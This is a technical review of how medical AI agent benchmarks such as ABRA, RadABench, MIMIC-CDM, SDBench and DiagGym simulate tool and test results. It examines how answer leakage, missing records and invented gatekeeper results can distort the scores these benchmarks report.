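An oracle helps much less when its response isn't the answer. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about 3D CT scans, reports that perfect tools reduced the error rate from 70% to 36% on measurement questions and from 72% to 49% on medical reasoning questions, but did little to improve recognition. Agents with these tools hit the step limit on 17–18% of the questions. Further training on tool use nearly eliminated that problem and raised accuracy from 46% to 64%. The remaining errors were mostly wrong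 conclusions from correct tool results, an error that ABRA's oracle tasks leave almost no room for.

### What happens when the tool is wrong

As in Geollm-QA, the oracle score doesn't measure whether an agent would notice a bad result, and here the agent has no images to check the result against. This matters for the use Maksudov and colleagues suggest from their results, in which a specialised model finds the abnormalities and a language model runs the workflow around it.

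A small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), tested this directly by giving four models an image-analysis tool that returned false findings. Their accuracy fell 75.0, 35.3, 15.0 and 5.6 percentage points below what they achieved without any tool, with the weakest models losing most. Only the two largest drops were statistically significant. Correct findings raised accuracy by less than false findings lowered it, and for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the loss was many times the gain.

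That pilot also shows why evaluations should report the share of tasks in which the agent calls the tool. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of 15 cases. It was right in the other 7, where it never saw the false finding. Its error rate was 20.0% across all 15 cases and 37.5% across the 8 in which it called the tool.

Tool faults also cause failures in clinical tasks more broadly. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected six kinds of tool failure into tasks where agents look up and update patient information. The nine model configurations they tested failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of these runs, though each had solved the same tasks without the faults. Adding a layer that checks tool outputs raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. A score near 1.00 with oracle tools therefore gives little reason to trust an agent with a fallible detector.

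ABRA's lung data would allow a less circular oracle. The dataset keeps each radiologist's outline separately, so a benchmark builder could have the tool return one radiologist's outline and score the agent against the consensus of the others. The response would contain plausible human error, and copying it would no longer guarantee a perfect score. If the agent could also see the images, its score might depend on whether it improved the outline or made it worse.

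### Does the gap come from perception?

The gap between the two versions can't be attributed to perception alone, because they differ in more than who finds the nodule. There are 151 image tasks and 51 oracle tasks, so they don't match one to one. Of the image tasks, 129 involve a single slice, while nearly half of the oracle tasks that Maksudov and colleagues analysed for copying involve a whole nodule. The tools and instructions also differ.

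But these differences don't explain the gap on the nodule tasks. The reference trajectories are the same length in both versions, with five calls for a single slice and 2 + 3N calls for a nodule that crosses N slices. Every model took fewer turns on average in the image version. The image version is also easier in one respect, because its single-slice instructions specify which slice to open.

The shapes the agents drew are stronger evidence than the gap itself. Depending on the model, the agents put a shape on the correct slice in 86.8% to 100% of the single-slice tasks. But the typical distance between the centres of the shape and the nodule was 34 pixels for the best model and 135 for the worst. The median nodule covers 120 square pixels, about the same as a circle with a radius of 6 pixels, so most of the shapes missed the nodule completely. The sizes of the shapes also suggest that the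 models weren't measuring anything. GPT-5.4-nano gave 69% of its circles a radius of exactly 18 pixels.

Perception here still covers two abilities, recognising a nodule and giving its position in pixels. A model might recognise the nodule but be unable to give its coordinates. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), which also has agents operate a medical image viewer, provides a way to separate the two abilities. In its brain MRI tasks, the agent chooses a diagnosis, and some tasks also require the key slices and a point in the scan where the evidence lies. If an agent gave the right diagnosis but the wrong point, its problem would be with location, unless it had guessed the diagnosis.

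The BI-RADS pair is weaker evidence. Its reference trajectory has 3 calls with the oracle and 2 + 7V calls with images, where V is the number of image series, so a case with the maximum of four series takes 30 calls. The models averaged 2.0 to 2.9 turns with the oracle and 4.3 to 13.4 with images. A low score with images could mean that the agent misread a lesion or that it never opened the slice showing the lesion. Guessing also raises these scores, so the BI-RADS gap could overstate or understate the effect of perception errors.

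Maksudov and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that no radiologist has checked the reference trajectories, which contain the steps that the task author considered necessary. The effect is visible in the BI-RADS oracle tasks, where eight of the ten models have a planning score of 0.80, the score an agent gets for making two of the three reference calls and no others. The third call lists the available series, but the agent's instructions already identify the open one.

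The nodule tasks use scans of only ten patients, all three datasets come from the United States, and each model attempted each task once. Maksudov and colleagues also note that ABRA doesn't capture how one component's error spreads to the next, and they don't claim that high scores mean an agent is ready for clinical use.

### RadABench's generated patients

ABRA's oracle tasks are short, and their instructions spell out the steps. RadABench tests agents that have perfect tools but must plan a longer sequence themselves. *Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (December 2024) introduced the benchmark and tested models such as GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) present the current version, RadA-BenchPlat, in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* This version has two layers, one with generated patients and simulated tools and one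 with real cases and working tools.

For the first layer, GPT-4 wrote 2,200 patient records, 100 for each of 22 combinations of body region and imaging method. Each record includes the patient's complaint, an abnormality, a disease, measurements, a radiology report and a treatment plan. A radiologist spent more than a month correcting the records. GPT-4 then wrote 11 question-answer pairs per record, 24,200 in total, on tasks ranging from outlining an organ to planning treatment.

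These records contain no images. In a published example, the patient is a 62-year-old woman with neck pain, and the "image" is a line of placeholder text. The agent calls a tool that identifies the body region, and the response is "Head and Neck", straight from the record. A second tool returns "X-ray". The agent next needs a detector for abnormalities, but the only ones on offer are for ultrasound of the limbs and MRI of the breast. It calls a diagnosis tool instead, which returns "Cervical spine degenerative changes", and then correctly reports that it can't finish because the detector is missing.

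These tools are label-based, although the labels describe invented patients. The diagnosis tool's description gives it a performance score of 0.75, and the platform stores that score next to the diagnosis. The score doesn't affect what the tool returns, because Zheng and colleagues make the simulated tools perfect so that any failure is the agent's. Diagnosis tasks therefore have the same circularity as in ABRA, since the tool's response and the reference answer come from the same record.

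Zheng and colleagues had three more clinicians review a random sample of 550 cases against eight criteria. One criterion was that the question, metadata and prompt must not directly reveal the answer. The clinicians passed 509, 501 and 493 cases on this criterion, an average pass rate of 0.911, so on average they found leakage in about one case in eleven. Zheng and colleagues call this average pass rate "positive percent agreement", but the clinicians may have objected to different cases.

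The clinicians reviewed only what the agent reads before it calls a tool, which Canedo and Chethan call the task channel. The clinicians' criterion doesn't cover the response channel, which is what the tools return. The pass rate could therefore be high even if a tool returned the reference diagnosis on request.

Even so, the agents often failed. The table gives the share of tasks they completed at three levels of difficulty.

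| Model | Regular | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.691 | 0.509 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 0.618 | 0.473 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.572 | 0.484 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.491 | 0.382 | 0.182 |

The 0.327 figure appears in the abstract in a sentence about real environments, but the results section lists it under the simulated layer, so neither misread images nor faulty tools can explain it. The longest tasks need nine kinds of tool, and each step depends on earlier results. For example, a treatment plan requires a diagnosis and measurements, which require outlines of the organ and the abnormality.

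Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the trouble to carrying out the plan. They added varying numbers of unneeded tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5's list. It ran the whole sequence without a failure in 85.6% of cases with few extra tools, but in only 42.5% with 169 tools on the list. Even then, the tools it called were on average only 1.28 insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the correct sequence. Typical mistakes were passing the wrong intermediate result to the next tool or losing track of which result answered the question.

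This qualifies ABRA's conclusion that current models are competent with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect oracle scores come from tasks where the agent follows a prescribed routine and copies a tool's response. Its predecessor completed only a third of RadABench's hardest tasks, also with perfect tools. The models and tasks differ, so the two results aren't precisely comparable, but an agent can clearly fail at long sequences of steps even when it never has to look at an image.

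### RadABench's real cases

The second layer has 165 real cases. In 55 of them, the agent locates organs and abnormalities on chest X-rays. The other 110 are brain MRI scans of tumour patients, half for diagnosis and half for writing a report. The tools are working models for outlining, detection, diagnosis and report writing, and they make mistakes.

To estimate how much the agents lose with these tools, Zheng and colleagues compare the best observed score on each measure with a reference ceiling:

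Δ = (U − C) / C × 100%

C is the highest score any tested system reached on the measure. U is the ceiling, calculated from the performance that the tools' developers reported, assuming that the agent uses the tools correctly. For overlap with the correct regions on chest X-rays, C is 0.513 and U is 0.591, so Δ is 15.2%. The largest Δ is 21.2%, for diagnostic accuracy (0.476 against 0.577), and the mean over six measures is 15.5%.

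Zheng and colleagues describe the best agents as about 15% below the idealised setting. However, their formula divides by C, so the ceiling is 15.5% above the best scores, which are therefore about 13% below it.

C doesn't describe any single system either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest diagnostic accuracy, while the agent system AgentClinic has the best overlap on chest X-rays. A hospital would have to pick one system, and that system's average gap would be larger.

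RadABench's ceiling is also much lower than an oracle's. It is 0.591 for chest X-rays, because it includes the errors that the tools made in their developers' own tests, while ABRA's nodule oracle makes an outcome of 1.00 possible. These errors lower both C and U, so they don't show up as a gap. The gap combines the agent's mistakes with any further accuracy the tools lose on new images. To separate the two, one could run the same tools on the 165 cases in the correct order, without an agent, and use the result as the ceiling.

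Subtracting the real-case scores from the simulated layer's completion rates would be wrong, because the real-case scores measure things like overlap and diagnostic accuracy, on different patients and a narrower range of body regions. Zheng and colleagues warn that the two sets of statistics "are not directly comparable". ABRA's two versions share a scoring rule and a set of scans, so the gap between their scores is easier to interpret, even though their tasks don't match.

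## MIMIC-CDM and SDBench: answering requests for tests that were never done

ABRA's agents request only what the dataset records. An agent that diagnoses patients can order any medical test, but a patient's record contains only the tests that the treating doctors ordered. If they never measured the patient's pancreatic enzymes, the benchmark has no label to return. MIMIC-CDM then returns a message that there is no result, while SDBench returns a made-up one. Either response can give the agent information about the diagnosis that a real laboratory wouldn't.

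### How MIMIC-CDM finds a recorded result

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. All came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall (257). The agent starts with a written history of the illness. It can then request a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, and it ends the episode by giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The tools work by replay, returning stored real results.

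A dictionary matches laboratory requests to the record. It maps synonyms and abbreviations to the recorded test names, and common panel names to lists of tests, so a request for a complete blood count retrieves the individual tests in that panel. Hager and colleagues added entries during early trials until the models no longer used any name that the dictionary lacked. A newer agent could still use a name that nobody entered. It would then get "NA", the response for a test without a match, even if the result is on file, and it couldn't tell whether the test was never done or the name just wasn't in the dictionary.

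For imaging, the benchmark searches the request for keywords that identify the type of scan and the body region. It returns the patient's earliest report for that combination, and the next report if the agent asks again. If there are no more reports, or there never were any, it replies that none is available and the agent has to try something else. Some rare scans count as a more common type, so a request for an MRI can return an MRCP, a special MRI of the bile and pancreatic ducts. A request for a physical examination always returns the whole examination. For laboratory tests, the dataset keeps only the first result of each, so the agent can't see whether a value is rising.

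Hager and colleagues also removed text that would have given away the diagnosis. They dropped patients whose history named the disease. They kept only the findings from each radiology report, because the radiologist's conclusion often contained the diagnosis. They replaced any remaining mention of the disease with three underscores, which MIMIC-IV also uses to hide names and ages.

These cuts make a replayed radiology report less informative than the real one, which would include the conclusion, but much of the evidence remains. In 82.7% of the appendicitis cases, the radiologist's report describes the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. The real report contains the same finding, so including it isn't leakage. The underscores, however, may leak the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues replaced disease names in case summaries with a placeholder, a simple text classifier recovered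 the diagnosis more often than from the untouched summaries, probably because the number and position of the placeholders differ between diseases.

### What a missing result gives away

Hager and colleagues list the denied requests among their study's limitations but defend the study with two arguments. First, MIMIC-IV contains all the data gathered during the hospital stay, so it should include whatever the diagnosis requires. Second, a useful clinical AI should cope when a scanner or a laboratory test is unavailable. But a broken scanner is unavailable to every patient, whatever their disease, whereas a test is usually missing from an old record because the doctors saw no reason to order it, a judgment that depended on the disease.

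An invented example shows how much an agent can learn from this. Of 1,000 patients, 250 have a certain disease. A test is on record for 90% of those with the disease, which is 225 patients, and for 30% of the others, which is also 225. Half of the 450 patients with a result therefore have the disease. Of the 550 patients without a result, only 25 do. Bayes' rule gives the same figures:

Pr(disease | result on record) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.50

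Pr(disease | no result on record) = (0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 0.045

Requesting the test changes the probability from 25% to either 50% or about 4.5%, before the agent has considered the result.

Whether this counts as answer leakage depends on how informative a real result would have been. Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease and that the test result is unrelated to it. With a real laboratory, the agent does best by always guessing "no disease", which is right for 70% of patients. In the benchmark, an agent that guesses "disease" whenever a result exists and "no disease" otherwise is right for 76%, so the benchmark leaks. If the test were nearly perfect, a real result would help the agent far more than knowing whether the test was done, and "not available" would leave it worse off than in a hospital. Leakage is therefore greatest for tests that doctors order very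 selectively but whose results are only weakly related to the disease, such as a routine check before an operation.

In MIMIC-CDM, a missing test result probably gives the agent information about the diagnosis. According to Hager and colleagues, the treating doctors ordered every category of laboratory test that the guidelines for the patient's disease require, which for pancreatitis includes pancreatic enzymes. An agent that asks for all the enzymes and gets "NA" can therefore rule out pancreatitis, whereas a normal enzyme level from a real laboratory would only make it unlikely. How often this helps depends on how many patients without pancreatitis lack enzyme results, and emergency doctors often measure the enzymes for any abdominal pain. The rule for rare scans has a similar effect. An agent that asks for an abdominal MRI and receives an MRCP learns that the doctors were concerned about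 the bile ducts or the pancreas, which makes appendicitis less likely.

### Evidence from later replay benchmarks

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such gaps can be. Its benchmark, EDBench-CP, replays the records of 9,302 patients with chest pain, also from MIMIC-IV. Every patient has an ECG on record, and 91.2% have a usable result for troponin, a protein that rises when heart muscle is damaged. But only 1,687 patients, or 18.1%, have a CT angiogram of the chest, the scan that shows blood clots in the lungs.

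Such a clot, a pulmonary embolism, was the main diagnosis for 290 patients, or 3.1%. If all 290 had the scan on record, the existence of a report would raise the probability from 3.1% to 17.2%, and its absence would rule out an embolism. A real scan would also have shown whether the patient had an embolism in most cases, so for this diagnosis the missing report may add little information. But the agent also learns from it that the doctors considered an embolism unlikely, which makes other causes of chest pain more probable.

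When an agent requests a test that isn't on record, EDBench-CP replies that no result is available, rather than inventing one, and still charges for the test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this reply "itself reveals what the team did not order". They ran ten open-weight models on 400 of the patients, and the share of requests that returned no result ranged from 11.4% to 60.2%.

The agents don't seem to be exploiting the gaps deliberately. Several kept ordering the same missing test until they ran out of steps. Hulu-Med-30A3, a model trained for medicine, spent 83.7% of its money on results that didn't exist. If such requests were free, it would move from ninth-cheapest to third-cheapest of the ten. The reported cost therefore depends partly on how well an agent predicts what the doctors ordered. Wu and colleagues regard this prediction as part of the task. But a doctor who orders a second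 troponin test in a hospital gets a second result, while an agent in EDBench-CP that makes the same sensible request is charged and gets no result if the treating team didn't repeat the test.

Wu and colleagues also publish a run in which the agent received more test results than it ordered. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, ordered a troponin test on a 55-year-old man for a suspected heart attack. EDBench-CP answers a request for any blood test with all the results from the blood draw, in this case 36. One was a D-dimer, a marker that often rises with blood clots, at about four times its upper limit. The agent changed its suspected diagnosis to pulmonary embolism, ordered the CT angiogram and reached the correct diagnosis in four steps.

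A real laboratory would have returned only the troponin result. The agent therefore benefited from the treating doctors' decision to measure D-dimer. Because a request for any blood test returns results from the whole draw, Wu and colleagues charge a flat $45 per draw to keep an agent from saving money by guessing the cheapest test name.

In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) built another benchmark from MIMIC data, covering nine possible diagnoses in 1,834 patients with abdominal pain. They note that the availability of tests "may encode clinicians' historical ordering". As a limited check, they trained a model to predict when an agent's current diagnosis was wrong, using the share of requested results that were missing as one input. Dropping that input, along with the stage, cost and delay of the episode, lowered the model's score only from 0.853 to 0.852, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is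 perfect. The share of missing results therefore added little. The check did not test the effect of which results were missing, the information that would point to a particular disease.

A more direct check would be to train a classifier to predict each patient's diagnosis from the list of tests they had, without the results. If it did better on new patients than always guessing the most common disease, the difference would show how much the gaps reveal about the diagnosis. Builders could then restrict the agent to tests that nearly all patients have on record. That would remove most of the gaps, but also much of the difficulty of choosing tests.

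### SDBench's gatekeeper

SDBench uses a language model to supply results for tests that were never done. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built the benchmark from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, and described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The agent starts with a case summary of two or three sentences. It can ask questions about the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model grades the diagnosis, and a cost estimator adds up the price of the tests.

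A gatekeeper answers the agent's requests. This is a language model that holds the full case file and decides what to disclose for each request. SDBench uses OpenAI's o4-mini, and the file it sees includes the final diagnosis. Physicians devised the rules it follows:

| What the agent asks for | What the gatekeeper should do |
|---|---|
| A specific fact about the history or examination | Answer briefly in clinical language |
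| A specific test | Give the result without interpreting it |
| Something vague or very broad | Refuse politely |
| Imaging findings, without ordering the scan | Withhold them |
| A finding that proves one particular disease | Disclose it only if the agent orders the exact test that confirms it |
| A diagnosis, an interpretation or a hint | Refuse |
| Something that the file doesn't contain | Invent a finding that fits the rest of the case |

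Knowing the diagnosis helps the gatekeeper follow some of these rules, because it has to recognise which findings would reveal the disease and invent results consistent with the rest of the case. But the same knowledge can influence every result it writes, and its instructions are the only safeguard. Other simulators, such as the one in the database benchmark BIRD-Interact, are restricted to a fixed set of actions.

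Nori and colleagues first built a gatekeeper that replied "Not Available", instead of inventing a result, when the file had no answer. In pilot studies with physicians and language models, a significant fraction of requests were for details that the published case didn't mention. An agent could tell from the reply that it had left the path to the answer, which discouraged reasonable lines of investigation that the original doctors hadn't followed. Missing information may be a bigger problem in published cases than in hospital records, because the people who write up a case select what to include and may leave out tests they considered irrelevant to the story.

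Instead of answering "Not Available", the final gatekeeper writes a result and doesn't mark it as synthetic. This removes the signal that "Not Available" gave, and an agent can now follow an unusual but sensible plan and get an answer at each step. But it also introduces a new risk, because Nori and colleagues describe the invented results as "what would likely have been found had the test been performed", and real patients don't always have the likely result.

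Suppose a quarter of patients have a disease, and a test is abnormal in 70% of them and 20% of the others. With real results, an agent that guesses "disease" after every abnormal result and "no disease" after every normal one is right 77.5% of the time. A gatekeeper that always returns the most likely result for the patient's true condition would give every patient with the disease an abnormal result and everyone else a normal one, so the same agent would be right every time. This is an extreme case, and a gatekeeper whose results varied as much as real ones wouldn't cause it.

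### Twelve invented answers in one case

Nori and colleagues publish a complete run of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. Each response in the run is labeled real or synthetic, but the agent couldn't see the labels. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. She has Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the body. Of the 21 responses the agent received, 12 were synthetic.

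After 15 questions, the agent ranked IgG4-related disease, another possible cause of the thickened tissue, first and Erdheim-Chester disease second. It ordered a blood test for IgG4, an antibody that is often high in IgG4-related disease. The published case doesn't give this patient's level, so the gatekeeper invented a normal one, 62 mg/dL with a reference range of 4 to 86. The agent then moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third.

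Next, it ordered a tissue biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation called BRAF V600E. It noted beforehand that foamy histiocytes with certain markers would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and that hardened areas in the bone shafts of both legs would strongly suggest it. The gatekeeper invented both findings, but the positive mutation result was real.

The agent might have reached the right answer from the mutation result alone. The invented biopsy had some support in the file, since the real mutation report mentions abnormal histiocytes. The IgG4 level is harder to defend, because it changed the agent's leading diagnosis and came from a model with access to the correct one. A gatekeeper given only what the agent had learned so far would have had less reason to choose a normal value. Yet the response breaks none of the disclosure rules, because it is just a number with a reference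 range for a test the agent ordered by name.

### What the review of 508 responses can show

To validate the gatekeeper, Nori and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 508 of its responses, some real and some synthetic. The physicians looked for clues that could leak the diagnosis, findings from tests that the agent hadn't ordered, interpretations that went beyond the result, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight responses as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

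This is good evidence that the gatekeeper rarely blurts out the answer. But a sample of 508 can't exclude a low rate of leaks. The highest rate p that is still compatible with a clean review, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^508 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.6% per response. If responses leak independently, the chance of at least one leak in an episode with 20 responses could then be as high as

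1 − (1 − 0.0059)^20 ≈ 0.11

That would be about 34 of the 304 cases. The true rate may well be zero, but the review alone can't show that.

Leaks may also cluster in cases with more telling details. This wouldn't matter much if the 508 responses came from about 25 complete episodes of different cases, because 25 episodes without a leak are also consistent with a leak rate of up to about 11% per episode. If the responses came from repeated runs of a few cases, the limit would be higher. Nori and colleagues don't report how many of the responses were synthetic, but if half were, the upper limit for synthetic responses alone would be about 1.2% per response.

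The flagged responses deserve attention even though the panel concluded that none of them leaked. Eight of the 508 responses were flagged (1.6%), and at that rate about 27% of episodes with 20 responses would contain at least one that a physician found questionable.

Even a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't reveal a slant toward the diagnosis, because there is no real measurement to check an invented result against. The invented IgG4 level would probably pass such a review, and so would each result from a gatekeeper that always gives patients the typical value for their disease.

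Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by having gatekeepers invent results for laboratory tests whose real results are in the record. They used open models instead of o4-mini and found that the invented values were less informative about the diagnosis than the real ones, which is evidence against a general slant toward the diagnosis. But they tested only laboratory results, and they warn that a gatekeeper could word imaging and biopsy reports so that they hint at the diagnosis. Two of the three invented results in the Erdheim-Chester case were imaging or biopsy reports.

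Any slant could also affect SDBench's comparison between models and doctors. The 21 physicians in the study used the same gatekeeper and diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% on the full set without MAI-DxO, but it spent $7,850 per case to the physicians' $2,963. The accuracy gap is far too large for a leak in 11% of episodes to explain. But if invented results do favour the correct diagnosis, an agent that orders more tests gets more help. The same would apply to comparisons between low-spending and high-spending agents, whose accuracy often differs by only a few percentage points.

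Microsoft hadn't released SDBench when Nori and colleagues wrote their paper, so outside researchers couldn't rerun its gatekeeper on the original cases. Microsoft could test the gatekeeper using results already in the case files. For example, the Erdheim-Chester file contains a real sedimentation rate of 70 mm/hr, a sign of inflammation. Microsoft could delete that value and every reference to it, ask the gatekeeper for the test, and compare the invented value with the real one. Repeating this for several hundred results, including some that were unusual for the patient's disease, would reveal any slant toward typical values.

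## HindAudit: measuring where the diagnosis enters clinical benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues compared invented laboratory results with real ones as part of HindAudit, an audit they published in November 2026. It draws on 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV.

HindAudit looks for hindsight, meaning information that exists only because someone already knows the diagnosis. Hindsight could reach the agent through three channels. The first is the diagnosis line, which states the final diagnosis in the simulator's input. The second is the retrospective history in the same input, which doctors wrote for the discharge summary. The third is the case text, the patient description that the agent reads. Benchmark builders often have a language model write this text from the discharge summary.

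Benchmark builders have mostly tried to keep the name of the disease out of simulated results and case texts. Zhu and colleagues found that the diagnosis line made almost no difference to simulated laboratory results, but the case text made diagnosis much easier, even after they deleted every diagnosis term on their list.

### DiagGym's trained simulator

SDBench's gatekeeper is a general-purpose model that follows written rules. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, instead trained a model on hospital records to write test results. Their simulator, DiagGym, is a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The training data covered 114,239 MIMIC-IV patients with 4,897 different diseases, and an average of 29 examinations per patient. DiagGym produces a result as follows:

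e_{t+1} = Φ(a_{t+1} | E_t, B)

B is the patient's profile, which includes the complaint, the medical history and the final diagnosis. E_t is the list of earlier examinations and their results, a_{t+1} is the examination the agent has just ordered, and Φ is the trained model. The output, e_{t+1}, is the new result, written as text even when it is a number. In training, Φ gets the profile and the real earlier results and learns to make the real next result more probable. After training, it can write a result for any examination, including ones the patient never had.

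Qiu and colleagues needed this ability because they use DiagGym to train an agent, DiagAgent, by trial and error. DiagAgent orders tests, reads DiagGym's results and earns rewards for a correct diagnosis, for relevant tests and for finishing in few turns. With replay, the exercise would stop whenever DiagAgent ordered a test missing from the record. DiagAgent itself doesn't receive the diagnosis, and Qiu and colleagues removed patients whose medical history already contained it.

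They also checked DiagGym's realism by having three physicians rate 100 generated cases. A majority found 95% of DiagGym's cases coherent, against 44% to 74% for three models that were only prompted. In a similar review for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two physicians judged about 94% of the simulated patients' turns realistic. Like SDBench's review, these plausibility ratings can't detect a slant toward the diagnosis.

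### How the audit separates the channels

Zhu and colleagues gave the simulators up to three versions of each patient's file. The full file contained the retrospective history and the diagnosis line, as in most benchmarks. A second version left out the diagnosis line, and a minimal version contained only the patient's sex and chief complaint, the main reason for coming to hospital. If results are more informative with the full file than with the second version, the difference comes from the diagnosis line. Comparing the second version with the minimal one shows the effect of the history.

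The simulators were DiagGym, four prompted gatekeepers, and a smaller model that Zhu and colleagues trained in the same format as DiagGym. The gatekeepers were open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and their instructions resembled those of SDBench's gatekeeper.

To measure how informative the laboratory results were, the researchers trained classifiers, called judges, to predict which of 50 diagnosis groups each patient belonged to. The main judge is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from the 300 most common laboratory measurements. A second judge uses boosted decision trees, which can also learn from combinations of values. The researchers trained both judges only on real results from other patients, then applied them to the real and simulated results of 460 test patients, with five simulated versions of every result.

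Because the judges were trained on data from real patients, they measure what someone who knows real medicine could infer from a simulated result. This is a fair proxy for what most agents could infer, but it is less suitable for DiagAgent, which was trained on DiagGym's results and could have learned patterns that exist only there. Testing for such patterns would require a judge trained on DiagGym's own output.

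Zhu and colleagues recorded the hypothesis, measure and pass mark before each of seven main tests. Five tested for leakage through simulators, one examined the case summaries, and one was a replication of the case-text result. Only the replication met its pass mark. They designed each test after seeing the previous outcome, so the record shows what they decided and when, but it isn't a single plan fixed in advance. Their other analyses, including all those of DiagGym, are exploratory or descriptive.

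### Signal retention

The audit summarises each simulator with one number, its signal retention:

retention = (p_sim − c) / (p_real − c)

Here p_real is the average probability that a judge assigns to the correct diagnosis when it reads the real results, and p_sim is the same average for simulated results. The chance level c is 1/50, or 0.02, because there are 50 diagnosis groups. A retention of 1 means that the simulated results are as informative as the real ones, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. A value above 1 would suggest answer leakage.

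For example, Zhu and colleagues looked separately at eight diagnosis groups that laboratory tests usually establish, such as acute kidney failure and hepatitis. The simple judge gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.264 with real results and 0.110 with results from the 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper. The retention is therefore

(0.110 − 0.02) / (0.264 − 0.02) = 0.090 / 0.244 ≈ 0.37

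so the gatekeeper kept a little over a third of the signal. Dividing 0.110 by 0.264 without subtracting chance would give 0.42, which credits the simulator with probability that the judge would assign anyway.

The table shows retention for all 50 groups when the simulators had the full file. In some runs they also had the patient's real earlier results, which makes their task easier, so only runs of the same kind are comparable.

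| Simulator | Real earlier results supplied | Retention, simple judge | Retention, boosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model (3B) | Yes | 84% | 81% |
| DiagGym (7B) | Yes | 77% | 82% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 (14B) | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| DiagGym (7B) | No | 72% | 76% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 (14B) | No | 16% | 43% |
| Gatekeeper, Phi-4 (14B) | No | 20% | 49% |
| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 (32B) | No | 32% | 58% |
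| Gatekeeper, Qwen2.5 (72B) | No | 27% | 62% |

The trained simulators kept most of the signal, but the gatekeepers lost much of it. The measured loss depends heavily on the judge. When results were written from the file alone, gatekeepers kept 16% to 32% of the signal according to the simple judge and 43% to 62% according to the boosted one. Some of the information evidently survives in a form that the simple judge, a weighted sum, can't use, and a stronger judge might detect more.

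Zhu and colleagues couldn't rule out that DiagGym had done well by memorising patients, because they couldn't find out which records it had trained on. So they also ran it on 225 patients that Qiu and colleagues had kept out of its training. With the simple judge, its retention was 70% on these patients and 72% on the main sample, so there was no sign of memorisation.

It is less clear why the gatekeepers lose so much. Zhu and colleagues had compressed the models to fit their hardware, but this seems to explain little of the loss, since an uncompressed copy of the 14B gatekeeper retained only 19% with the simple judge, against 16% for the compressed one. The 72B model was not clearly better than the 32B model either. The trained simulators probably did better partly because they learned from the same hospital as the judges and picked up its usual ranges and patterns, while the gatekeepers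 had only general medical knowledge. Results from a second hospital would show how much this matters.

### Why hiding the diagnosis from the simulator changes so little

Adding the diagnosis line raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, for the small trained model, and had no measurable effect on the gatekeepers. The judges could detect other differences, so a lack of sensitivity alone doesn't explain this. In one registered test, the probability of the correct diagnosis was 0.143 lower with the 14B gatekeeper's results than with the real results (95% interval 0.114 to 0.172), whereas a leak would have raised it.

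The diagnosis line adds so little partly because a simulator without it can often infer the diagnosis from the retrospective history in the rest of its file. A text classifier given only this history identified 55.9% of diagnoses, while a judge given all the real examination results identified 40.0%. About half of the histories contain a diagnosis word, and over 40% list a procedure.

Removing the history as well slightly lowered the probability that the judge gave to the correct diagnosis, by 0.014 to 0.059, with the largest drop for DiagGym. A builder who wants to keep hindsight out of the simulator should restrict the whole file to what was known when the patient arrived, because deleting only the diagnosis line would have almost no effect.

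These results cover only laboratory tests and don't rule out a slant toward the diagnosis in SDBench. Zhu and colleagues kept all patient records on their own server, so they tested no proprietary models. A more capable model might retain more of the signal or make better use of the diagnosis.

### Typicalization

A simulator can lose information overall and still make individual results too helpful. Zhu and colleagues measured this through typicalization, which means replacing an atypical real result with one typical of the disease. They counted a normal result as atypical if at least 60% of patients with the same diagnosis had an abnormal result on that test, and checked how often the simulator made such results abnormal.

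The 32B gatekeeper did so for 61% of these results with the full file and 39% with a minimal file containing only the patient's sex and chief complaint. Some typicalization therefore happens without hindsight, perhaps because the model infers a likely disease from the complaint or tends to write abnormal results for hospital patients. Hindsight accounted for less of the typicalization with the 72B gatekeeper, where the share was 61% with the full file, 58% without the diagnosis line and 53% with the minimal file.

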